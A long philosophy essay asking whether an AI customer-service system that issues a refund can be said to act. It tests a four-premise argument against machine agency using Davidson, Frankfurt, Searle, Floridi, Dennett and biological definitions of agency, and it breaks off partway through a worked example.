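# Action without understanding: whether a system that only processes data can act

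## The question and the argument to be tested

The philosophy of action asks what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to one. Someone who raises a hand to greet a friend does something, whereas a hand jerking in sleep is something that happens to the sleeper. Philosophers of action have mostly studied healthy adult humans, whose ability to act nobody seriously doubts, so they could skip a question that arises with computer programs that write letters, change files and pay out money. Does a machine that processes and communicates data, with nothing in it that understands the data as a person would, do anything at all, or do things merely happen in it and through it?

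A customer writes to an online shop that her parcel never came. Without an employee seeing any of it, a system reads the message, checks the courier's tracking record, refunds 40 pounds to her card and replies, "I have refunded you. The money will arrive by Friday."

If a clerk had handled the complaint, nobody would hesitate to say that she refunded the customer, told the customer so, and made a promise about Friday. (Philosophers call the last two speech acts, things one does in saying something.) With the system, there are at least four possible answers to who did these things. Perhaps the system did them, or the shop did them with the system as its tool, or the engineers did them some months in advance. Or perhaps nobody did, and the refund is an event with causes and consequences but no doer, like a branch falling on a car. The verbs "reads", "checks" and "refunds" don't show which answer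 is right, because people use such verbs loosely, even of things they don't believe can act. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), lists examples that a sceptic might give, among them volcanoes destroying villages and detergent cleaning stains.

The phrase "without human understanding" can also mean two things. One is that nothing in the system understands as a person does. The other is that no person at the shop understood what the system processed or sent, though the customer presumably understood her own complaint and the answer to it. Either can be true without the other. If an employee approved every refund before it went out, a person would have understood the case even if the machinery understood nothing. And even if the system did understand the complaint, no person at the shop would have understood it.

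In the refund case, it is given that no employee understood anything, but whether the machine did is disputed. The argument below is about the machine. The lack of an employee who understood matters more for attribution, which means treating an event as the act of a particular person or body, whether or not they knew of it. It also matters for communication, although the sociologist Elena Esposito holds that communication does not require a sender who understands.

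### How the refund comes about

A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for a programming tool made by OpenAI. The software converts the incoming text, called the prompt, into a sequence of integers, each representing one token in the model's vocabulary. The model uses that sequence to compute how likely each token is to come next. The software selects one, adds it to the end and repeats the computation until the response is complete, then turns the integers back into text. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its output, so that it answers a complaint, for example, instead of continuing it.

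None of this can transfer 40 pounds. For that, the shop needs an agentic system, which is software that runs a language model in a loop with tools. A tool is any program that the model's output can trigger. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the term "agentic system" both for designs in which programmers have fixed the order of the steps and for those in which the model's output determines what happens next. It gives customer support as a natural application and mentions refunds among the tasks the software can handle.

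In the second kind of design, the refund might go as follows. The software assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message. The model outputs a short text in a fixed format that names the tracking tool and an order number. An ordinary program looks up the order and appends the result, "no delivery recorded", to the prompt. The model runs again on the longer text, and this time its output names the refund tool and the figure 40. The program passes the request to the payment service, appends the confirmation and runs the model once more. Now the output contains no request for a tool, so the software sends it to the customer and stops. In Bolin's account, too, every turn ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Inside the loop, both that sentence and "I have refunded you" mark the point where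 the software returns control to the user, though the refund message may also do more.

In this design, the model only produces text and a conventional program transfers the money, so if anything refunded the customer, it was the whole arrangement and not the model alone. The model also doesn't need to remember the conversation, because the tool that Bolin describes resends all of it with each request. The growing transcript links the checking of the record to the payment. Anyone who says that the system believed the parcel was lost therefore has to say whether that belief was in the transcript, in the numbers fixed by training, or in the computation while it ran. A clerk's belief also raises hard questions, but they are not quite the same.

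### Agents, symbols and aboutness

In computer science, "agent" is a loosely defined technical term. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. Wong complains that Russell and Norvig never defend the assumption that artificial systems are agents. In their usage, the refund system is an agent by definition, which leaves no question about whether it is one. The philosophical sense is narrower. An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens to it or in it, and an agent is something capable of action. In this sense, "agentic system" only names a kind of software and leaves open whether the software is an agent. The two usages still conflict often enough that the Canadian research consortium IVADO held a symposium on the problem in May 2026, which Facal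 (2026) reports on in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

Wong also separates the question of whether a particular stretch of behaviour was an action from the question of whether a system can act at all. Philosophers had been able to merge the two when they discussed humans. If a system cannot act, none of its behaviour is an action, and there is no point in sorting its outputs into deeds and accidents. Only the question about particular behaviour is open for the clerk, but for the refund system we must first ask whether it can act at all.

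The case against the system rests on a distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. A rule such as "if the status field contains the letter L, send the amount in the price field to the payment service" is purely syntactic. A program can follow it even if nothing in the program connects L with lost parcels. If the shop replaced every L with a 7, in both the records and the rule, the program would run just as before. The integers inside a language model are similar, since the computation works only on the numbers. Whether enough of this symbol handling can give rise to meaning is a separate question. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, thought it could not, because a program manipulates symbols, while a brain attaches meaning to them.

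Intention and intentionality are easy to confuse, partly because "intentional" is the adjective for both. An intention is the state of aiming to do something, or the aim with which one does it. Intentionality is the property of being about something. The clerk's belief that the parcel is lost has intentionality because it is about the parcel, but it is not an intention, since she may believe this and plan to do nothing. Her intention to refund the customer also has intentionality, because it is about the customer and the money. In the argument below, "intentional" always means done with an intention, and "aboutness" means intentionality.

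The courier's tracking record is about the parcel only because people made it and read it that way, which philosophers call derived intentionality. The clerk's belief seems to be about the parcel without anyone having to interpret her, which they call original intentionality. Understanding is the grasp of what symbols or situations mean. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in an ability, an inner model or an experience, and the answer affects the argument.

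### Four premises

One objection to artificial agency that Wong reports is that to act is to do something for a reason, and a system without any understanding has no reasons, so it cannot act. This objection can be stated in terms of aboutness as an argument with four premises.

1. A system acts only if something it does is intentional under some description.
2. Nothing it does is intentional unless it comes from states of its own that are about something.
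3. It has such states only if it understands what they are about.
4. A system that does nothing but process data does not understand.

So a system that does nothing but process data does not act.

Premise 1 comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s set the terms of the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. On his view, this is one event under three descriptions. The person didn't mean to alert the burglar, but doing so is still her action because the same event is intentional when described as flipping the switch. Clumsy and ignorant agents can therefore satisfy the premise, since it requires only that what they do be intentional under some description.

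Premise 2 is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, on which a movement counts as intentional because beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Some philosophers deny that such states are causes and would replace the phrase "comes from", but they too explain an action by the agent's goal or intention. The words "of its own" exclude the tracking record, whose aboutness is derived from something else. Premises 3 and 4 roughly follow the reasoning in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* that the symbols a computer processes are meaningless to it, so its inner states are pure syntax and are not about anything.

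The argument is valid, which is to say that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Write A for "the system acts", I for "something it does is intentional under some description", R for "it has states of its own, about something, from which such a doing comes", U for "it understands what those states are about" and D for "it does nothing but process data". The premises then have the form:

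A → I; I → R; R → U; D → not-U.

Suppose D. Premise 4 gives not-U. Since R requires U, not-R follows, then not-I, and then not-A. Anyone who thinks a pure data processor can act must therefore reject at least one premise.

Applying this to the refund requires one more claim, that the shop's system only processes data. Taken literally, that seems false, since the system also moves money. The phrase has to mean something like "any mind the system has comes only from running a program that handles symbols by their form". It can't just mean "is a machine", because Searle, the best-known defender of this line of thought, counted human beings as machines of a special biological kind and allowed that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips. He denied that the program alone would make it think.

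The argument also has a weak point in its wording, because it works only if "understands" has the same sense in premises 3 and 4. If it means consciously grasping a meaning, premise 4 is plausible, since it is easy to believe that a refund program lacks that experience. But premise 3 is then hard to believe, because it says that every state with aboutness needs the experience, and a clerk's belief that the shop closes at six is about the shop even while she is asleep. If "understands" instead means being able to respond fittingly to what symbols stand for, premise 3 is more plausible. But premise 4 then has to be tested, and a system that reliably tells lost parcels from late ones may already have a little of this ability. A defender needs a single sense that makes both premises plausible, and it is not obvious that there is one.

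### Who rejects what

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues reject premise 1 because they find a minimal agency in bacteria, which regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to stay alive. Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence, also rejects it. Daniel Dennett and Tollon (2023) would most naturally reject premise 2. Dennett would credit a system with beliefs and aims whenever doing so predicts its behaviour, while Tollon, in *Artificial Systems*, holds that agency is not something we discover in the world and that when we ascribe it we are asking about responsibility. The ethicist Dominic Martin, in Facal's report, does not rely on premise 3, since his conditions for agency include representing the world and having goals but don't mention understanding. Alan Turing would have rejected premise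 4 because he believed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, that computers could come to understand language. John Searle accepted all four premises. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the paper that introduced his Chinese Room thought experiment, he argued that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality.

Someone can reject a premise of the argument and still deny that machines are agents. Barandiaran told the symposium that present systems are better described as intelligence without agency, because they do not maintain themselves as living things do. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm, also concluded that language models are not agents, on the grounds that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

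One can also keep premise 1 but draw a narrower conclusion. Jeff Sebo, another speaker, distinguished three kinds of agency. Minimal agency requires goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to revise these in the light of reasons. If premise 1 defines only intentional agency, the argument shows at most that the refund system lacks that kind, and the system may still act in the minimal sense.

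Searle wrote in 2014 that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so were no danger to us by themselves. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) replies that he had it backwards, since the danger lies in the effects of the machines' behaviour, whether or not they are conscious. This reply does not challenge any premise of the argument, but it seems right about effects. Once the 40 pounds have arrived, the customer can spend them whether or not the system can act. But if the money has not arrived by Friday, it will matter to her whether anybody promised it.

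## Action: the difference between doing something and something happening

A person who has knocked a cup off a table may say "I didn't mean to", admitting that she did it and denying only that she intended it, or "Somebody pushed me", denying that she did anything. Premise 1, that a system acts only if something it does is intentional under some description, has to allow for both excuses, which is easier to check with people than with software. The premise rests mainly on two papers, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) and "Agency" (1971), both reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

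### Coffee, tea and reasons

A man may spill his coffee on purpose, tip out his cup on purpose while mistakenly believing it holds tea, or spill the coffee because someone jiggles his hand. He spills the coffee in all three cases, but for Davidson the spill is his action only in the first two, where he tips the cup himself. The man who expected tea did not intend to spill coffee, but he did intend to spill what was in his cup, and the two spills are the same event. When someone jiggles his hand, he does nothing intentionally, however we describe the event.

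On this view, a person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of the event under which the person did it intentionally. The event is then an action however we describe it, even though it may be intentional under only some descriptions. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though the man is Polonius and there is only one killing. A clerk who confuses two customers with the same surname and refunds the wrong one has still acted, because she intentionally paid the person whose name was on her screen.

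Mistakes such as miscalculating or misreading also count as actions, because the person was intentionally calculating or reading and failed to do it correctly. If the shop's system pays out 400 pounds instead of 40, the overpayment is the system's mistake, in Davidson's sense, only if the system was trying to pay the right amount. If it wasn't trying to do anything, the overpayment is a fault, like a clock running slow.

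In the 1963 paper, Davidson argues that an action is intentional because of a pair of states, which he calls a primary reason. One is a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. The clerk, for example, wants to settle justified complaints and believes that sending 40 pounds will settle this one.

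Davidson adds that the primary reason must cause the action. Suppose the clerk also wants to clear her desk before lunch and knows a refund will close the case. Either reason would make sense of the payment, but perhaps only one is why she paid. Several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, as we understand a driver's raised arm once we see it as a signal. Davidson objects that a driver can have a reason to signal, and raise his arm, without raising it for that reason. He thinks the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action.

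The refund system seems to have something similar. Its prompt contains the shop's instruction to refund customers whose parcels are lost, and the line "no delivery recorded". Together these favour a refund and cause the output that requests one. Deleting either would probably change the output. But the instruction expresses what the shop wants, and the tracking record comes from the courier. To count as the system's primary reason, they would have to give rise to a want and a belief of its own. Davidson's account doesn't settle whether they do, so someone who believes in artificial action can accept premise 1 and argue about premise 2 instead.

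### Causes that go astray

The causal part of this account has a well-known difficulty. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead and believed that shooting would kill him, and this desire and belief did cause the death. It still seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the desire and belief cause the intended result, but not in the way that intentional action requires.

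To rule out such cases, David Armstrong proposed that the events have to follow, at least roughly, the plan in the agent's reasoning. Here the agent planned to pull the trigger and have the bullet hit the victim, and the pigs were not part of that plan. Davidson was unsure whether this proposal fully dealt with such cases, but he thought another kind of case posed a worse problem.

A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Nothing outside him interfered, and his want and belief caused exactly the movement that they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. It doesn't help to require that they first cause a further want to loosen his grip, because that want could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes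 must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

Later causal theorists have tried to fix this by requiring the intention to keep guiding the movement until it is complete. A climber who lets go on purpose could tighten his grip again if he saw his partner reach a ledge, whereas the unnerved climber's fingers open whatever he intends. This requirement seems to separate the two cases. But it means that whether a movement is an action depends less on its causes than Davidson thought, and more on the agent's control during it.

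This matters less for premise 1 than one might expect. The criterion in "Agency" uses the word "intentionally" but includes no account of what acting intentionally consists in, and Davidson ends that paper by admitting that he has no analysis of agency that avoids the concept of intention. If no causal analysis works, premise 2 needs restating, but it could still be true that whatever acts does something intentionally.

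Deviant causal chains are possible in machines too. Wong contrasts an output that a system produces through learning with one that results from a glitch in a circuit. If the refund system really did want to settle the complaint, and its efforts overheated a chip, which garbled the output into a valid request for 40 pounds, the right customer would get the right sum by accident. Wong points out that this contrast does not show that the normal output is active in any substantial sense. A clock can show the right time because it works or because it happens to have stopped at that time, and neither is an action.

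### The spider and the strings

Harry Frankfurt disagreed with the causal theorists. He thought that a movement counts as an action if the agent guides it while it is going on. In *The problem of action* (1988), first published in 1978, he grants that actions have causes, as other events do, but denies that an action must by its nature have any particular kind of history. Guidance need not involve constant effort. Frankfurt gives the example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill, satisfied with its speed and direction, and never touches the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance because he is ready to step in.

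In Frankfurt's best-known example, a spider moves its legs when it walks along the ground. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider doesn't move them. Frankfurt holds that a person raising an arm differs from the arm merely going up in the same way. He also holds that the ideas philosophers use to explain the human case, such as intending something or having a reason for it, do not apply to spiders. So those ideas cannot be what distinguishes action from mere movement in general. If he is right, premise 1 is false, since a spider acts without doing anything intentionally under any description.

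A defender of the premise can deny that spiders lack intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, asks how sure we are that they lack them and points to research on spider cognition. This is a fair challenge to Frankfurt, who did no experiments, but it helps the premise only by lowering the requirements for having an intention. If a spider's modest abilities are enough, it is harder to be confident that no software could have an intention.

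The defender can also argue that the two contrasts are different. One entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the spider's goal-directed activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. Another notes that the meaning of the question "What is an action?" depends on what we contrast actions with. Davidson was mostly separating what a person with intentions does, such as pouring coffee, from what happens to that person, such as tripping over a rug. Frankfurt was asking what separates any active creature from one that is being moved. These questions may well need different answers, though it is then partly a choice which answer we treat as defining "action".

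*Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie* argues that guidance is not enough even for the lower level, because guidance only carries an action out, while a cause has to start it and an aim has to give it a direction. The point about aims seems right whether or not one agrees about causes, since nobody can correct a movement without some standard for when it has gone wrong.

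The refund system does have something like correction. If the payment service returns an error, the software adds it to the transcript, and the model's next output may request the payment again or ask the customer for another card. A system whose steps were all fixed in advance by programmers has much less of this. But Frankfurt requires that the agent do the guiding, not just some mechanism. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which serves a purpose and adjusts to circumstances, yet he doesn't count it as something the person does. A sceptic can say that the refund loop is the same kind of process, with no agent guiding it. She can also compare the system to the spider whose legs a boy moves with strings, with the engineers, who did their work months ago, in the boy's place. This second comparison is weaker, because the boy chooses each movement of the legs and no engineer chose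 this refund.

### Acting without thinking

Much of what people do involves hardly any thought, so both accounts have to explain habit, skill and absent-mindedness. Davidson can explain skill with little difficulty. Most people can't say how their fingers move when they tie their shoelaces, and many couldn't make the same movements without the laces. Davidson replies that they do know what they are doing under one description, namely moving their fingers in the way it takes to tie the laces. The description is trivial, but that is enough to meet the criterion. He also allows that someone can do a thing intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding, like a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and can't tell whether the last is legible.

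Habit is similar. A clerk who has approved refunds for years may click "approve" while thinking about her holiday, and she still means to approve the refund. If she absent-mindedly approves one she had decided to refuse, she has made a mistake, but she was still intentionally working through her cases.

An intention is harder to find when people doodle during a phone call, shift in a chair or drum their fingers on a table. They don't seem to be aiming at anything, but these movements are not like a hand jerking in sleep. Frankfurt elsewhere places idle drumming between action and mere movement, as a case of being active without acting. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman go further in *Agents and Their Actions*, arguing that some human actions are not intentional under any description. Other philosophers have extended Frankfurt's idea of guidance to automatic and habitual action, since someone can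 guide her fingers without planning to move them. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) identifies problems in earlier versions of the theory and recommends Anscombe's approach, on which actions differ inherently from mere movements.

If drumming one's fingers is an action, Davidson's criterion is too strict, because it requires an intention in every action. Premise 1 requires only that a system that acts does at least one thing intentionally, and a person who drums her fingers does many other things intentionally. A counterexample to the premise would be a creature or machine that acts but never does anything intentionally. Frankfurt's spider may be one.

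### The accordion effect

The man whose light switch alerts a burglar illustrates what Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect: we can stretch the description of what a person did to include more and more of its consequences. Davidson insists that only the description stretches, while the action remains the movement of a finger. He therefore holds that all actions are bodily movements, a term he uses broadly enough to include deciding and computing. An action must also start with an intention. A naval officer sinks a ship if he presses a button to order tea and it fires a torpedo instead, but not if a wave throws him against the button.

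Suppose the shop's manager switched the refund system on in March and the customer got her 40 pounds in July. The manager acted intentionally in March, and what she did caused the payment. She had never heard of this customer, but the man at the switch hadn't heard of the burglar either. Her connection with the result is in one respect closer than his, because she wanted customers with lost parcels to get their money back. Davidson points out that such a want is never for one particular act. Any number of different refunds would satisfy hers.

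Davidson argues that a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear has done all she will do before he dies, so the killing takes no longer than the pouring. By the same reasoning, the manager's part was over in March, which is odd because the parcel had not yet been lost or even ordered. Davidson later changed his mind about when such a killing takes place, but whatever the right answer is, the manager was doing nothing about this customer in July.

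A more serious problem is that the accordion effect applies too widely. The customer intentionally wrote a complaint that caused the refund, but nobody would say that she refunded herself. Davidson can avoid this result because his formula says only that agents cause what their actions cause, and causing a refund is not always the same as refunding someone. In a footnote he imagines that Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. Jones did not shoot Clifford, and Davidson leaves open whether we should say that Jones killed him. The accordion effect therefore picks out several people who helped to cause the refund, among them the manager, the engineers and the customer. To identify the shop as the one who paid, we need further facts about attribution, such as whose money it was and who had authorised the payments.

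The footnote also matters for the dispute about machines. If the system is an agent, it stands between the manager and the refund much as Smith stands between Jones and the death, and it is less clear that she made the refund. Someone who denies that the system is an agent can still say that the manager refunded the customer, since no other agent stands between her and the refund. Pär Ågerfalk, whose view Wong discusses, wants artificial agency to depend on human agency and describes machines as acting autonomously on behalf of people and organisations. Wong answers that a machine whose agency depends on ours would still be acting, so we would still have to explain how it can.

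In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest the assumption, common in decades of AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. Perhaps the manager, the software and the payment service refunded the customer together. This is compatible with premise 1, because the manager can supply the intention for the whole arrangement, but it leaves open whether the software contributes like a colleague or like a cash register.

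We also can't use the accordion effect to find out whether the system acts, although Davidson considered it a mark of agency. If Jones hits a ball through a window, Jones broke the window, and we say that the ball broke it only as shorthand for saying that its movement caused the break. "The system refunded her" might be the same kind of shorthand. To know whether it is, we would already have to know whether the system's first step was an action, and Davidson concedes that the accordion effect gives no clue to what makes a first step an action.

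### Two ways to look for an agent

Wong sorts the two sides into sceptics, who treat talk of machines doing things as only a manner of speaking, and believers, who take artificial agency for granted. He complains that neither camp has examined the question systematically. In his account, one can study a system's architecture, as a physiologist studies an animal's workings, or its behaviour, as a field biologist studies a new species she can't dissect.

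On the architectural approach, we start from clear cases of agents, find out how they are organised internally and ask which parts of that organisation agency requires. Wong puts Davidson and Anscombe here, although neither wrote about mechanisms, because both require a capacity to act for reasons. Physiologists look instead for central control of the body, as opposed to reflexes, and other theorists look for the organisation of a living thing. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, also takes this approach, defining an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency.

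The refund system isn't alive, but it has something like central control, because the model's output determines which tools run and in what order. The four-premise argument is about whether it can act for reasons. Wong's main worry about the approach is chauvinism, since the clear cases of agency are all humans and animals. A system's failure to resemble them proves little unless someone can show that no other architecture could support agency.

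The behavioural approach is to check whether a system behaves as if it were acting. Wong treats Turing's imitation game as one such test, since a machine that people can't tell from a human in conversation would seem to think, and thinking is ordinarily a way of acting. He finds this too demanding as a test of agency, because an agent could behave very differently from us. Dennett's test is less tied to human behaviour. It is whether we need to credit the system with beliefs and desires to make sense of what it does, or whether we could explain it just as well using the laws of physics or knowledge of its design.

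Engineers can predict the refund from the design alone when programmers have fixed all the steps, but when the model's output determines the next step, they may predict better by asking what a helpful clerk would want to do. Dennett could therefore judge the two designs differently, even when they send the same customer the same 40 pounds.

The weakness of behavioural tests is that people see agency too readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed it even to animated geometric figures. Wong adds that we would stop attributing agency to a system, however well it had behaved, if we found no plausible basis for agency inside it. If the refund system turned out to be an enormous list pairing every possible complaint with an answer, most people would stop saying that it had decided anything. Dennett might ask why, if they could still predict its behaviour as well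 as before.

Wong concludes that we need evidence of both kinds, and he applies this to ChatGPT. On the architectural side, its developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward, and he thinks this may give it goals in some sense. On the behavioural side, it converses well, but its poor results on tests of abstract reasoning, such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, made him hesitate. Those results are out of date, since later models have done much better on the first version of that test. That removes one of Wong's reasons for doubt, but we still don't understand well enough how the architecture produces the abilities, which was another.

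### Paying, telling and promising

Premise 1 looks most doubtful when we take "acts" in the widest sense. Alvarez and Hyman hold that there are inanimate agents, and if they are right, the refund system could be an agent without any intention. But so, presumably, could a detergent, and the customer who asks who refunded her is not asking about agency in that sense. The premise is also doubtful in Frankfurt's sense, in which spiders act, unless spiders have intentions. In *Action*, Luca Ferrero treats it as uncontroversial that action involves a goal, a change in the world and a subject with direct control. Arguably, something could have all of these and never intend anything.

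The premise is more plausible for some kinds of action. Davidson observes that some verbs, such as "assert", "cheat" and "lie", describe things that people can only do intentionally. But a clerk can pay someone unintentionally by pressing the wrong key. So a defender of artificial agency might say that the system paid the customer the way a spider walks, with guidance but without intention.

She cannot say the same about the message. If asserting is always intentional, the system asserted "I have refunded you" only if it did so with an intention. Promising that the money will arrive by Friday also seems to require an intention.

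## Agency without a mind: thermostats, bacteria and programs that pursue goals

If the refund system paid the customer the way a spider walks, without intending anything, then something other than an intention must make the payment something the system did. Engineers and biologists often call things agents without attributing intentions to them, and several theorists have tried to turn this usage into a definition. This section applies their definitions to four cases: a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room cools, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, a chess program, and the shop's refund system. None of the definitions mentions understanding, but they differ on which of the four are agents.

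### Rules that can change

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) set aside whether software has a mind and ask whether it can do good or evil. They propose that an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus, an autonomous one can also change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes.

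A simple thermostat is interactive, because a fall in temperature closes its switch. But it does nothing until the temperature changes, and its rule stays the same until someone turns the dial. A thermostat that learns when the household comes home can use its clock to start the heating while the temperature is steady. If the household comes home late for a month, it starts the heating later.

For Floridi and Sanders, whether something is an agent depends on a level of abstraction, which is roughly the set of features an observer chooses to record. Someone who records only the room temperature and the heater will find that the learning thermostat has changed its rule. An engineer who also records its memory will find one fixed program whose output depends on the temperature, the time and its record of past evenings, and will see only a change of state. Similarly, the bacterium *E. coli* becomes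 less sensitive to a steady concentration of sugar, so the same concentration affects its swimming differently at different times. A biologist who tracks the chemistry of its receptors could describe this with a fixed rule too.

This makes the refund system hard to classify. After the customer's message arrives, the system takes several steps without further input from her. This looks like autonomy if we record only messages and payments, but if we also record what the tools return, each step is a response to a stimulus. Whether the system adapts is just as unclear, because training fixed the numbers in the model, but the growing transcript changes how the model handles the same complaint. The shop's manager and its engineer could classify the system in opposite ways, and on this account both could be right.

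The relativity isn't fatal, because once we have decided what to record, whether the system meets the conditions is a fact about the system. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, accordingly reads them as conditions on what a machine is like inside, not on how willing people are to see it as an agent. But somebody still has to choose the level, and a customer who asks whether the system refunded her probably doesn't think the answer depends on how much of the machinery she can see.

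### Acting without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argued that language models can act successfully without needing to understand anything. Until now, he says, people knew this kind of agency only from animals and from the gods and spirits they believed in. He contrasts it with a sea wave, which affects its surroundings but can't learn to do so better. ChatGPT's developers, on the other hand, used reinforcement learning to improve its replies. Floridi has continued to defend this view and to deny that language models really reason.

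Part of his evidence that they lack intelligence is out of date. In January 2023, ChatGPT gave a foolish answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, but later models rarely get such questions wrong. His other argument, that the models work on the form of a text and not on its meaning, doesn't depend on their making mistakes. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, observes that whether a system is intelligent probably depends on how we define intelligence. The refund system has some if intelligence is the ability to solve problems, but it may have none if intelligence also includes understanding and grasping.

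Searle could agree that programs act if acting only means making a difference and learning to make a better one, since he never denied that programs have effects or that engineers can improve them. But he would reply that we mean something else when we say that the clerk acted. Floridi's argument shows that premise 1 is false for one useful concept of agency, but not that we use this concept when we ask who refunded the customer.

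Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" sounds like the same idea. Competence here is the ability to do the right thing reliably, and comprehension is a grasp of why it is right. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It does well to do this because it then gets all the food, but it doesn't need to know the reason. Natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this way. Dennett thinks Turing made a similar discovery about arithmetic. Human clerks who knew what numbers were had done this work, and Turing saw that a machine could do it without knowing what numbers are.

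Dennett, however, holds that comprehension consists of competences and comes in degrees. A clerk who can process ordinary complaints, notice a suspicious one and explain the refund policy to a new colleague comprehends the policy better than one who can only process ordinary complaints. Floridi can reject premise 1 and keep premise 4, that a system which only processes data does not understand. Dennett has to doubt premise 4 as well, because on his view a data processor with enough of the right competences would understand.

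### Norms of its own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, take a stricter standard from biology. Their first requirement is individuality, meaning that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by continually producing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

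Their next condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent is an active source of its dealings with its environment. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still flies where it wants. They also considered statistical measures of influence. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way on the way down. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. With S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment and Q for all the conditions on their interaction, they write:

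dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and its environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third adds that, for a limited time T, the agent's state changes some of the conditions, p. By pushing off, the diver goes from solid ground into free fall, which changes the conditions under which the first two equations run. One weakness, which Barandiaran and colleagues admit, is that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable.

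The last condition is normativity. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they don't serve any of the person's goals or norms. A kitten is also not acting when its mother warms it, because the mother provides the warmth, even though it is good for the kitten. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It produces its own membrane, drives its own movement, and will die if it keeps failing to find food, so there is a difference between success and failure for the bacterium itself. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore count it as an agent, without assuming that it believes or wants anything.

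They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. Under this definition, being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because other processes, such as a network of habits, might sustain themselves in a similar way. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from protocells to human autonomy and argues that in agents goals take the place of equilibria. A marble at the bottom of a bowl, for example, is in equilibrium but has no goal of being there.

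The thermostat, an ordinary chess program and the refund system all seem to fail the 2009 paper's criteria for agency. People decided where each system begins and ends and what counts as success. The paper explicitly excludes systems that only satisfy norms set from outside, for example by optimising a function that someone else has fixed. If the refund system paid nobody for a month, the shop would have a problem, but the software would carry on as before.

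Figà-Talamanca considers a possible counterexample, a self-driving car whose software steers it to a petrol station when fuel runs low. He answers that the software preserves itself only by preserving the car. This answer isn't quite convincing, since a brain also preserves itself by keeping a body fed. A better answer is that a cell uses its food to rebuild itself, while a car only burns its fuel.

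### What a system would do if its outputs had other effects

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would lie there just the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this contrast to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule that takes the information available to the system and gives an output.

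Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it chose only with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

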